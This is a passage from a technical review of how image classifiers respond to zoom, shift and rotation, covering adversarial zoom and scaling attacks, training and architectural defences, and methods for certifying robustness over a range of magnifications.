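A network trained on rotations and noise in separate stages kept only the robustness from the last stage. Training on both at once, with gradually larger rotations and stronger noise, preserved much of each kind of robustness but lowered accuracy on unchanged images by about 26 points compared with ordinary training.

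At these limits, the table is stronger evidence that the two kinds of robustness are separate than that one harms the other. Noise training left accuracy under rotation almost unchanged, and the ordinary network's accuracy under noise was already near zero, so it could not fall much further. The harm is visible at weaker limits. For example, VGG16 became less stable under noise of 2/255 as Kamath and colleagues widened the range of rotations in training. Networks they trained against stronger noise also gave less stable labels under rotation and shift.

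Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, identify one way invariance itself can cause harm. They consider shifts in which pixels that leave one side of the picture reappear on the other. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. To give the same score after every such shift, it must use the same weight for every pixel, so its score depends only on the picture's average brightness.

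A linear classifier that is invariant to shifts can use only the sum of the pixel values. If it has to tell a black picture of 1,000 pixels from one with a single white dot, the sums are 0 and 1, so adding slightly more than 0.0005 to every pixel of the black picture moves its sum past the halfway point. If the dot is always in the same place, a classifier that uses only that pixel tolerates changes of nearly 0.5. Singla and colleagues extend the result to some simple neural networks. A classifier that is invariant to zoom might have a similar weakness, but the mathematics for shifts doesn't establish this.

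A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, added layers whose output changes predictably when the input is rotated or rescaled. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks that combined these layers with ordinary ones resisted noise better than ordinary networks, without adversarial training. A ten-layer network built entirely from the special layers kept 64.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard gradient attack with noise of up to 0.01, a smaller limit than 4/255.

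The advantage was less consistent on pictures that already had blur, fog or other damage. With the same amount of adversarial noise, accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 7.28% for the ordinary network, 13.59% with added rotation layers, and 2.95% with both rotation and scale layers. The main comparisons also rely on gradient attacks, which can fail when a network's gradients are uninformative. Wang and colleagues did not test zooming, so it is unknown whether the same networks resist both noise and zoom.

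These results conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues built the symmetry into the layers, while Kamath and colleagues found the loss when they trained networks, including some with built-in rotation symmetry, on increasingly large rotations. The loss may therefore come more from the range of transformations in training than from the built-in symmetry.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect spatial robustness to reduce ordinary accuracy less than noise robustness does. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* treats the rotated or shifted versions of a picture as a family. If no picture belongs to two families and every member of a family has the same correct label, then with unlimited data, a classifier can give one answer per family without losing accuracy. Noise limits don't divide pictures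 into separate families this way, because the sets of pictures within the limit around two different pictures can overlap.

Mild zooms may fit this description, but strong ones do not. At m = 8, the desk and the sofa in the earlier example produce the same close-up of a keyboard, so their families share an image. The promise of robustness without losing accuracy therefore applies, at most, to a range of magnifications that preserves the label.

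### When a zoom undoes adversarial noise

A zoom can also correct a classifier's mistake. In *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), the network Inception v3 classifies a cat picture with added noise as "desktop computer". Zooming in by a factor of only 1.002 makes "tabby cat" the more probable label again.

The input of Inception v3 is 299 pixels wide, so this zoom moves the content at the sides by 0.3 pixels. That is enough to weaken finely patterned noise. If the noise adds 4 brightness levels to one pixel and subtracts 4 from the next, bilinear interpolation reduces the 4 to 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6. The cat hardly changes, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. The noise near the centre survives because the zoom barely moves it, but the attacker tuned all of the noise to work together.

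In July 2017, other researchers had recently argued that self-driving cars would be hard to fool because their cameras record objects at many scales and angles. Athalye responded with noise that works across a whole range of scales. The attack changes what the search tries to maximise:

average over random m of [score of the wrong label for zoom(x + δ, m)]

Here x is the photograph and δ is the noise. At each step, the program enlarges or shrinks the altered picture by several random amounts and calculates how to change the noise to raise the average score. It then updates the noise within the limit. Noise that works only at one exact alignment does little to raise the average, so the search tends to produce patterns that survive interpolation. A coarse pattern, in which blocks of neighbouring pixels change by the same amount, would lose much less of its effect than such noise when shifted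 by 0.3 of a pixel.

The resulting picture fooled the network at every scale Athalye wanted, even when the noise covered only the cat. Athalye then added rotations, shifts, further noise and brightness changes to the random transformations, and produced a picture that stayed adversarial under all of them. Athalye tested on newly drawn random transformations, so the noise was not just tuned to a fixed list.

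A small zoom is a poor defence if the attacker expects it, because the attacker can prepare one picture designed to fool the classifier at whatever magnification is applied. This differs from an adversarial zoom, in which the attacker chooses the magnification.

### Pictures that change when a program shrinks them

Image-scaling attacks exploit the resizing step that comes before most classifiers. Shrinking a picture from 2,240 pixels across to 224 with plain bilinear interpolation uses at most 4 of every 100 original pixels. An attacker who alters only those pixels can make the small version show something else while the full-size picture looks almost normal. Averaging over all the original pixels during resizing removes most of this weakness. The weakness is mainly in the resizing, because the classifier may label the small picture correctly.

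In *Resolution Attack*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025) produce a similar effect without relying on skipped pixels. They use an image generator that builds a picture from noise in many steps. In most of these steps, one text prompt controls the coarse shapes and another controls the fine details. The finished picture may look like a guitar at full size and a dog when small, because shrinking removes the details and keeps the shapes.

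In one experiment, five ImageNet classifiers were tested on generated pictures of 512 by 512 pixels and on the same pictures shrunk to 64 by 64. An attack succeeded if the classifier named the intended object in each version. The success rate ranged from 43.6% for Inception v3 to 71.4% for ResNet-50.

A size change reveals the second object, but this is not a zoom, because both versions show the whole picture. The program then resizes each one to the classifier's input size, so the objects fill the same share of the frame and only the amount of detail differs. Yu and colleagues also intend people to see the second object in the small version. If people see a dog there, "dog" is a reasonable label, and the classifier has followed a change in what the picture shows. Another difference is that an adversarial zoom can start from an ordinary, unprepared photograph.

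## Training, architecture and inference methods that reduce the sensitivity

A defender can change how a classifier is trained, how its layers work, or how many views of an image it uses before giving a label. Each approach addresses only some of the causes of errors under zoom. Training on varied magnifications exposes the classifier to more object sizes, and blurring inside the network reduces aliasing, but neither restores the parts of an image that a crop has removed. Most of the best-measured gains are for rotations and shifts, so how much these methods help against zoom is still partly a guess.

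### Retraining on zoomed photographs

The most direct remedy for unfamiliar object sizes is to train on magnified pictures. In *Adversarial Zoom Lens*, Hu and Shi built ImageNet-ZI, a training set of 500,000 enlarged photographs made in the same way as those in ImageNet-CS. They report that training a ResNet50 on this set improved its robustness "to some extent" compared with the ordinary network.

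The retrained network was not tested with the zoom search that had fooled the ordinary ResNet50 on 33.7% of images, so the effect of retraining on worst-case accuracy is unknown. It is also unclear whether the test crops came from photographs in the training set. If they did, the retrained network could do well just by memorizing those photographs.

Training on ImageNet-ZI is closer to random augmentation than to adversarial training, to which Hu and Shi liken it. The dataset contains every crop, whether or not the network misclassifies it, and an ordinary ResNet already labels 75% to 85% of the comparable crops in ImageNet-CS correctly. Standard training also already includes these magnifications. Its crops cover 8% to 100% of an image's area, and clipping 60 pixels from both the width and height of a 500 by 375 photograph keeps 74%.

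Azulay and Weiss found that augmentation with resized pictures helped mainly within the range of sizes used in training. They trained ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, with randomly shrunken pictures on a black background, or with randomly enlarged and cropped pictures. They then measured how often a one-pixel shift changed the label at different picture sizes. A defender who expects magnifications from 0.7 to 1.5 should therefore train on that whole range. ImageNet-ZI does not cover it because it contains no zoomed-out pictures.

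### AugMix and better general training

AugMix alters each training image in several ways, for example by rotating or shifting it, and blends the results with the original. An extra term in the loss penalises the network when its predictions differ between the original and the altered versions. The usual alterations do not include zooming, so any added robustness to zoom must come from training on the other alterations.

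In their paper on scaled images, Hu and Shi used ImageNet-CS to test a ResNet50 trained with AugMix. They also tested ResNet-RS-50, which has an updated training recipe, and NF-ResNet50, which leaves out the normalisation steps between layers. All three outperformed the ordinary ResNet50 on the zoomed photographs, but the AugMix model and ResNet-RS-50 still lost accuracy steadily as the crops tightened.

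Higher accuracy under zoom doesn't necessarily mean lower sensitivity. Suppose one network's accuracy falls from 80% to 70% at some magnification and another's falls from 84% to 73.5%. The second is more accurate both with and without zoom, but each keeps 87.5% of its original accuracy. For shrunken images, Kirupakaran found that tolerance largely follows ordinary accuracy, so choosing a more accurate classifier may help as much as a special training method.

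### Training on the worst of several transformations

Random augmentation can leave rare errors in place. Suppose a network labels a photograph correctly at 19 of 20 magnifications. If training picks one of the 20 at random on each pass, it uses the failing one in only 5% of passes. Correcting that error would raise the network's average accuracy on the photograph from 95% to 100%, but its worst-case accuracy from 0% to 100%. Training that minimises average loss therefore gives little weight to an error that an attacker could always exploit.

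Engstrom and colleagues address this with worst-of-ten training:

1. Draw ten random transformations of the training picture.
2. Run the network on all ten and calculate the loss for each.
3. Update the network using only the one with the highest loss.

In the example, the ten randomly drawn magnifications include the failing one with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so training would use it about eight times as often as with a single random draw. Training takes roughly six times as long, because each update requires ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each. The finished network requires no extra computation.

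The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and tested them with the same range of rotations and shifts as in their attack:

| Training | Unchanged images | Random transformation | Worst on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| Standard, without random crops | 70.81% | 59.09% | 16.52% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
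| Worst of ten | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised average accuracy on transformed images by 5.2 points but worst-case accuracy by only 1.5, and it lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 10 points. Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering accuracy on unchanged images.

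Random augmentation did much better on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, raising average accuracy from 60.93% to 90.92% and worst-case accuracy from 2.80% to 58.90%. That still left a gap of 32 points between average and worst-case accuracy. Worst-of-ten training raised worst-case accuracy further, to 69.17%.

These tests did not include zooms, but worst-case training should be easier for a centred zoom because only the magnification varies. Training could try 20 evenly spaced magnifications at every update. If forward and backward passes take equally long, this would multiply training time by about 10, compared with nearly 390 for trying all 775 combinations on Engstrom and colleagues' grid.

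### Penalising changes in the prediction

Worst-of-ten training rewards the correct label on a transformed picture. An invariance penalty also rewards giving the original and the transformed picture the same class probabilities. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, by Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, tests several versions. One of the most effective uses:

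loss = ordinary loss on the transformed picture + λ × difference between the two predictions

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the network gives "snail" 90% and "isopod" 10% for the original image, but 50% each for the transformed one. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be 0 if the predictions matched.

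On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels, the accuracies were:

| Training | Unchanged images | Worst on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.11% | 9.52% |
| One random transformation | 89.93% | 58.29% |
| One random transformation, with penalty | 89.47% | 73.22% |
| Worst of ten | 91.76% | 71.17% |
| Worst of ten, with penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% |

Training with the penalty and a single random transformation gave slightly better worst-case accuracy than worst-of-ten training without the penalty, and took much less computation. It also slightly outperformed a network designed to handle rotations, which reached 71.64% when trained with random rotations. Ordinary accuracy for the best combination in the table was 1.7 points lower than with standard training.

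On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, worst-of-ten training with the penalty raised ordinary accuracy from 95.48% to 96.13%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the varied angles of the numbers in the original photographs, which make tolerance of rotation useful on the ordinary test too. Object sizes vary in most photograph collections, so a penalty for zoom might also do little harm to ordinary accuracy, but they did not test one. The penalty is low for any stable prediction, correct or not, so the training range has to end before the crop shows a different object.

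It is less clear that stabilising a network's internal features would help. Across Kirupakaran's 20 classifiers, the stability of the features under shrinking was almost uncorrelated with the characteristic scale (r = −0.003). But with so few networks, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.53 to 0.48, so a moderate correlation is still possible.

### Blurring before subsampling

Blurring is a remedy for aliasing. Many networks use max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window and discards the rest. In 2019, Richard Zhang proposed splitting this into two steps, as Azulay and Weiss describe. The network first takes the maximum at every position, and then blurs the result before discarding any values. The following example uses windows of two values and a blur with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼:

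| Step | Original row | Moved one pixel to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Ordinary max-pooling | 0, 4, 4, 0, 0 (sum 8) | 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 (sum 4) |
| Maximum at every position | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| After blurring | 0, 1, 3, 4, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 3, 4, 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| Every second value | 0, 3, 3, 0, 0 (sum 6) | 0, 1, 4, 1, 0 (sum 6) |

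With ordinary pooling, the sum halves when the pattern moves by one pixel. With the blur, it stays the same.

The improvement in full networks is smaller because later nonlinear steps can reintroduce aliasing. When Azulay and Weiss tested three ImageNet networks with added blurring, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of labels if the images were a different size from those used in training. For photographs unlike those in the training set, the rate reached 20% even with ordinary crops.

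A more thorough redesign, the convolutional network AFC, does better. It also changes the nonlinear steps to prevent aliasing. In Shifman and Weiss's tests, its label stayed the same under every one-pixel shift of the crop for 97.28% of images, compared with 89.79% for ConvNeXt-T, an ordinary network of similar design. AFC was less accurate, at 74.91% against 78.29%.

The blur requires little computation. Removing subsampling altogether would require far more, because the last feature maps of a ResNet-50 would grow from 7 by 7 positions to 224 by 224, or 1,024 times as many.

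Azulay and Weiss's proof suggests that preventing aliasing should also help with very small zooms, because it covers changes that move different regions of an image by different amounts, as long as each feature moves as a unit. A 1% zoom nearly meets this condition, but a 1.5× zoom does not because it makes the features themselves much larger.

### Pooling over positions and over scales

A method that makes a classifier less sensitive to shifts can do nothing for changes of size. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) modified VGG-16, an older network whose final layers depend on exact positions, by adding layers that average each filter's output over the whole image. They trained and tested the networks on 160 ImageNet classes.

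Shifts of up to 50 pixels lowered the original network's accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points compared with centred pictures. A version with averaging at several depths lost 5 points, and its mean accuracy across the shifts was 63.6%, close to the original's 64%. A simpler version lost 6 points, had a mean accuracy of 66.4%, and needed 98% fewer trainable parameters. Both versions also need less storage than the original.

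Neither version improved on the original network when the researchers scaled the pictures by factors from 0.1 to 2. Every network was most accurate at the pictures' original size and became less accurate as they were shrunk or enlarged. The original network tolerated shrinking slightly better than the versions that relied most on averaging. Averaging over positions removes information about where a pattern is, but the filter still has to match the pattern's size.

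A network needs to pool over scales to become less sensitive to size. *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (2026) distinguishes two main designs. One applies rescaled copies of the filters to the image, as Sosnovik and colleagues do, and the other applies the same network to rescaled copies of the image, as in Jansson and Lindeberg's scale-channel networks.

The algebra is simplest for the second design. Let C(s) be the score for "snail" when the network receives the original picture enlarged by a factor of s. If an attacker first zooms in by m, the same channel receives a picture enlarged by s × m in total, so:

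score in channel s after the zoom = C(s × m)

Since log(s × m) = log s + log m, a zoom shifts the scores along a logarithmic scale axis, much as moving an object shifts a filter's outputs across the picture. Taking the highest score over all possible scales would cancel the shift completely. A real network has only a few channels. With five, each 1.41 times the scale of the last, the scores might be:

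| Zoom m | s = 0.5 | s = 0.71 | s = 1 | s = 1.41 | s = 2 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2.83 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The highest score stays at 0.9 up to m = 2. At m = 2.83, keeping that score would require a channel at s = 0.35, which this network lacks. A zoom of 1.2 falls between channels, so the highest score may change slightly. Adding channels reduces both problems but requires more computation. If the network processes every resized copy in full, these five channels require 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.75 times as much computation as one copy at the original size.

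The algebra also holds only if the zoom removes nothing. If the attacker crops away part of an object, shrinking the crop can't recover it. Jansson and Lindeberg got good results at sizes not seen in training, but with digits that stayed completely in view, so their results are weak evidence about tight crops of photographs.

### Encoders that adjust for object size

A network can also estimate an object's size and correct it before recognition. Suppose a dog appears at 0.8 of a chosen standard size, so the network enlarges it by a factor of 1/0.8. If the image is first zoomed by 1.25, the dog is already at the standard size and needs no correction. When both estimates are right, the later layers receive the dog at the same size either way. If the second estimate were 0.9 instead of 1.0, the network would make the dog 11% too large.

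In *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer*, Rahman, Yang and colleagues (2025) add this kind of correction to the internal layers of existing networks. A small added network adjusts its estimate repeatedly until the estimate stops changing, and it can resize different regions by different amounts. They tested it on four pretrained transformers (ViT, DeiT, Swin and BEiT) and report better accuracy and more consistent predictions on ImageNet images with some regions resized. The repeated adjustments add computation to every prediction.

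The method's mathematical model of resizing keeps the edges of the picture fixed, so one region can grow only if another shrinks. A centred zoom, by contrast, enlarges everything and pushes the margins out of the frame. The reported gains therefore don't show how well the method would resist an adversarial zoom.

*Vision encoders should be image size agnostic and task driven* (2025) argues for a larger change and presents a proof of concept in which the encoder selects patches at several zooms, regardless of image size, and processes them in repeated steps. Such an encoder could process a small object at high zoom and still take in its surroundings, but an attacker might be able to influence which patches it selects.

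### Voting over several views

A defender who cannot retrain a classifier can still change how it is used. Engstrom and colleagues apply several small random rotations and shifts to each incoming picture and choose the most common label. On ImageNet, voting changed accuracy as follows:

| Training | Unchanged, one view | Unchanged, voting | Worst on a grid, one view | Worst on a grid, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
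| Standard | 75.96% | 73.19% | 31.42% | 40.21% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 65.96% | 72.44% | 32.90% | 44.46% |
| Worst of ten | 76.14% | 74.92% | 52.76% | 56.45% |

Voting combined with worst-of-ten training gave the highest worst-case accuracy, but accuracy on unchanged images was about one point lower than with standard training. Each view needs its own run of the classifier, so ten votes take ten times as much computation. On handwritten digits, however, voting reduced the standard network's worst-case accuracy from 26.02% to 18.80%.

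The same method could use several magnifications, but the vote would not always produce a winner. On five successive crops of the snail photograph, from N = 30 to N = 54, Hu and Shi's ResNet50 classified the image as "snail" twice, "isopod" twice and "leaf beetle" once, so a vote would end in a tie. Voting works best when errors occur only at isolated magnifications, as they tend to with aliasing, and it can't correct a classifier that fails throughout a range.

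An attacker could also choose a zoom at the edge of the expected range. If the attacker zooms in by a factor of 1.2 and the defender's views rescale the result by 10% either way, some views have a total zoom of 1.32, where the classifier may be less reliable. Others have a total zoom of 1.08, but with a border where the attacker's crop removed the scene.

### Choosing the crop

Shifman and Weiss avoid multiple runs by selecting one crop in a way that a shift rarely affects. Their method has three steps:

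1. Give every possible crop of a fixed size a score that depends only on its pixels.
2. Select the highest-scoring crop that also scores higher than its eight immediate neighbours.
3. Run the classifier on that crop alone.

When the camera's view shifts by one pixel, most of the possible crops still appear in the new picture with the same pixels. If the highest-scoring crop is one of them and no new crop scores higher, the classifier receives an identical input. The crop doesn't have to be centred on the object, so even a score based on a fixed random pattern works.

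For a picture of n by n pixels, crops of k by k and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the chance that an attacker can change the label is at most:

1 − [(n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ)]²

With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is 1 − (83/87)², or 9%, so at least 91% of labels should stay the same under every one-pixel shift. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the guaranteed share falls to 42%. Both figures assume that the highest score is equally likely at any position. They are averages over many images, so they don't certify the label of any particular photograph.

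The measured results were better than the guarantee. With the random pattern, the changes were:

| Model | Accuracy | Labels stable up to 1 pixel | Labels stable up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.11% to 82.66% | 93.45% to 98.68% | 84.16% to 89.88% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33% to 67.77% | 85.37% to 97.91% | 65.25% to 83.75% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47% to 78.10% | 94.35% to 98.28% | 85.65% to 86.20% |

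Shifman and Weiss call the loss of accuracy negligible, which is fair for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP but not for ConvNeXt-L, which lost more than five points. Some loss is unsurprising because the classifier receives only 39% of the picture's area. The method needs no retraining, and scoring each of the 7,225 possible crops takes one multiplication and sum.

The guarantee does not extend to zoom, because interpolation changes almost every pixel value. After a zoom of 1.01, the new image generally contains no exact copy of any crop from the original, so a score based on a random pattern could select a completely different location. For the same reason, the proof does not cover shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

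A version for zoom would have to compare crops of several sizes, all resized to the same number of pixels. A crop 140 pixels wide in the original would correspond to one 154 pixels wide after a zoom of 1.1. The score would also have to change very little under interpolation, which rules out the random pattern. As with scale channels, the best crop size could still fall between the available sizes or exceed the largest one.

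## Proving that no zoom within a range changes the label

A certificate is a proof that, for one image, no transformation in a stated range changes the label. A failed attack does not prove this, because a better search might find a zoom that does change the label. Worst-case accuracy is therefore at most the accuracy left after an attack, and at least the certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate.

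### Why a grid of magnifications is not a proof

Suppose a tester runs a classifier on the snail photograph at m = 1.06 and m = 1.07. The margin, which is the score for "snail" minus the highest other score, is 0.05 at the first magnification and 0.04 at the second. The label is right both times, but the margin could still fall below zero at m = 1.064. A finer grid makes this less likely but still leaves smaller gaps untested.

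The two results would amount to a proof if the tester knew how quickly the margin can change. If it can change by at most 5 per unit of m, the lowest value it could reach between the two points is:

(0.05 + 0.04)/2 − 5 × 0.01/2 = 0.02

This is above zero, so the label can't change in the gap. Such a limit is hard to find for a neural network, because a limit that holds for every possible input is usually far too high to prove anything. Smoothing changes the classifier so that its answers can change only slowly. The alternative is to leave the network as it is and calculate limits for one image and one narrow range of zooms at a time.

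### When a program can check every image

Exhaustive checking works if the zoom range produces only finitely many different images, as it does with nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies the closest source pixel instead of averaging several. Take an output pixel 20.5 pixels from the centre of a 224-pixel image. As the zoom factor m rises from 1 to 1.25, its source position moves from 20.5 to 16.4 pixels from the centre, so the output pixel copies five different source pixels in turn. It stays the same between switches. Counting the switches for all the rows and columns gives fewer than 1,300 different images over the whole range, and a program can run the classifier on every one.

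*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) presents VeriVis, a system that skips settings of a transformation when they produce an image it has already checked. This does not weaken the guarantee. VeriVis treats the classifier as a black box, so the network's size affects only the running time. It returns either a proof or an image that the classifier gets wrong.

With bilinear interpolation, almost every change in m alters some pixel slightly, so no long range of m produces identical images that can be skipped. A computer stores m with limited precision, so the number of settings is finite, but there are about 10¹⁵ 64-bit floating-point numbers between 1 and 1.25.

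### Smoothing, and why two zooms don't make one

A smoothed classifier makes many randomly altered copies of an image, runs an ordinary network on each, and returns the most common answer. The voting over several views described earlier does the same with fewer copies. Smoothing adds a theorem that bounds how much the vote can change.

The theorem is easiest to apply to shifts. Suppose the random copies are shifted with a standard deviation of σ = 30 pixels, and the network labels 99% of them "snail". If an attacker shifts the picture first, each copy has the attacker's shift plus a random one, which together make a single shift. The network therefore votes on the same family of pictures as before, in slightly different proportions. The vote is certain to stay the same for any shift smaller than:

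R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here p₁ is the winner's share of the vote, p₂ is the highest share any other class could have, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With shares of 99% and 1%, R is 15 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 70 pixels. (The two shifts combine exactly only if the program fills the gap at the edge with mirrored content.)

Voting over random zooms doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same, because each digital zoom interpolates between pixels. For example, a row of pixels might be all 0 except for a value of 100 two pixels from the centre. A single zoom of 1.5625 gives the output pixel three places from the centre a value of 92. Two successive zooms of 1.25 have the same total magnification but give that pixel a value of 60, because the second zoom averages pixels that the first has already averaged. If an attacker zooms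 the picture before the defender's random zooms, the network votes on pictures that zooming the original directly would not produce, so the original vote doesn't prove what the new one will be.

### Covering the gaps between sampled magnifications

*TSS* avoids this problem by voting over copies with random pixel noise instead of random zooms. Noise adds exactly, so the formula for R applies, with R now an ℓ2 distance between images. If σ = 0.5 and "snail" wins 99% of the vote, no change to the image with an ℓ2 distance below about 1.16 can alter the result.

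A zoom of 1% can have an ℓ2 distance of 25.9, as in the earlier example of a sharp edge, so one such guarantee covers almost no zoom at all. The solution is to use many guarantees, each covering the magnifications close to one sampled point:

1. Divide the range into evenly spaced magnifications and make the zoomed image for each.
2. Calculate an upper limit, M, on the ℓ2 distance between any zoomed image in the range and the nearest sampled one.
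3. Run the noisy vote on every sampled image and calculate R for each.
4. Issue the certificate if "snail" wins every vote and the smallest R is greater than M.

In step 2, the program places a second, finer set of points between each pair of samples and measures the distance at each. It also uses each pixel's position and the contrast around it to calculate how fast the squared distance can change. Suppose the squared distance is 0.50 at one fine point and 0.54 at the next, 0.0001 away, and can change by at most 1,000 per unit of m. Between these points it can reach at most 0.52 + 1,000 × 0.0001/2 = 0.57, so the distance is less than 0.76. That is below 1.16, and the vote for "snail" cannot fall below about 79% between the two points.

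The fine points require only pixel comparisons. The network runs only on noisy copies of the coarser samples, up to 10,000 per sample, and the program stops early once the result is clear. M does not depend on the network, so a tester can calculate it once for a set of images and reuse it for other classifiers.

Zooming out adds a black border, which makes some pixels drop suddenly from the picture's values to zero. The limit on how fast the image can change with zoom doesn't hold at these jumps. A 224 by 224 pixel image has at most 448 jumps, so the program lists them and calculates the distance separately on each side of each jump.

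### Results on ImageNet

In *TSS*, the range for scaling is ±30%, or magnifications from 0.7 to 1.3. On 500 ImageNet photographs, the accuracies were:

| | Ordinary network | Smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No zoom | 74.4% | 50.8% |
| Most damaging zoom found | 49.8% | 36.4% |
| Certified for the whole range | No certificate | 26.4% |

The smoothed classifier's true worst-case accuracy is therefore between 26.4% and 36.4%. For the ordinary network, only an upper limit of 49.8% is known. A user who wants the most correct answers under known zoom attacks would still choose the ordinary network, since the smoothing that provides the guarantee also lowers accuracy on unchanged photographs by nearly 24 points.

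In *TSS*, zooming made the ordinary network mislabel a third of the photographs it had labelled correctly. This is close to the 33.7% in *Adversarial Zoom Lens*, although the range in *TSS* includes zooming out with a black border.

More noise gives a larger R for the same share of the vote, but the network recognises fewer of the noisy pictures. With σ = 0.25, accuracy without a zoom rises to 58.8%, but certified accuracy is only 7.2% because each guarantee covers such a short distance. With σ = 1, accuracy without a zoom is 33.8% and certified accuracy is 17.4%.

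The smoothed classifier compares better with the ordinary network when the attacker can also change the brightness by up to 30%. The ordinary network's accuracy then drops to 8.8%, while the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy is still 23.4%. The smoothed classifier also does better on CIFAR-10 with the zoom alone, where 58.8% of photographs have a certificate for the ±30% range and the ordinary network labels 51.2% correctly under attack.

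### Imitating the zoom with a network

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, apply smoothing to transformations that are too complicated for a hand-derived limit. They train a second network to imitate the transformation:

imitated zoom = H(F₁(m) + F₂(x))

F₁ turns the magnification m into a list of numbers, F₂ does the same for the image, and H turns their sum back into a picture. Changing m acts much like shifting the sum, and two shifts in a row equal one shift by their total. Two zooms in a row don't combine exactly, because the second has to encode the finished picture again. GSmooth accounts for this mismatch by adding random noise to the sum as well as to m. A larger mismatch shrinks the range of magnifications it can certify.

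The imitation is also imperfect, so the certified range has to shrink to allow for its error. If ε is the largest error and A is a constant that depends on the imitating network, a certified radius of R for the imitation gives a radius of at least R × (1 − Aε) for the real zoom. For example, if R = 0.32 and Aε = 0.05, the radius is at least 0.304, just enough to cover a range of ±0.3. The value of ε must be the true maximum over the whole range, because measuring the error at only a sample of magnifications could miss a larger error between them, just as testing a grid of magnifications could miss a label change.

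At a radius of 0.3, the certified accuracies for scaling were:

| Images | GSmooth | *TSS* |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.9% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.3% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.2% | 37.8% |

*TSS* is ahead on all three datasets, although its lead on CIFAR-10 is hardly larger than the sampling error for 500 images. Its lead is plausible because its limit uses the exact formula for scaling. GSmooth is more useful for transformations that have no such formula. Hao and colleagues use it to certify 44.6% of CIFAR-10 photographs against zoom blur, the streaking that appears when a lens zooms during an exposure. The older methods in their comparison could not handle zoom blur. They did not test GSmooth on ImageNet.

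### Enclosing each pixel between two lines

The alternative to smoothing keeps the original network and calculates what outputs it could produce for the images in the range. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) does this with a system called DeepG. For each pixel, DeepG finds one straight line that stays below the pixel's value at every m in the range and another that stays above it.

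Consider an output pixel 20 pixels from the centre of a row. The original values at distances of 20, 19 and 18 pixels are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. As m rises from 1 to 1.1, the pixel brightens along a bent curve:

| Magnification m | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Lower line, 0.20 + 5.6(m − 1) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Upper line, 0.31 + 5.6(m − 1) | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
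| Lower of two upper lines | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

A simpler method would record only that the value is between 0.20 and 0.76, an interval five times as wide as the gap of 0.11 between the lines. It also would not record that all pixels share the same m, so the proof would have to cover pictures that no zoom produces, such as one in which a pixel has its value from m = 1 and its neighbour from m = 1.1.

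To find the lines, DeepG samples some values of m and fits the tightest lines that are correct at those samples. It then calculates how far, at most, the true curve could go past each line between samples, again using a limit on how quickly the curve can change, and moves the line by that amount. In one rotation example, the fitted lower line starts at 1.07, and the correction moves it down to 0.97.

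A program called a verifier then passes the lines through the network, layer by layer. Adding and multiplying by fixed weights keeps them straight, but a ReLU bends them, so the verifier encloses the result in new lines that leave some extra room. After the last layer, it has limits on the class scores. If these guarantee that "snail" always scores at least 0.3 more than every other class, the label is certified. If the lower limit on that margin is −0.1, the result is inconclusive, because the true margin could still be positive. Splitting the zoom range into narrower pieces reduces the bending and often makes a proof possible, but each piece needs its own calculation.

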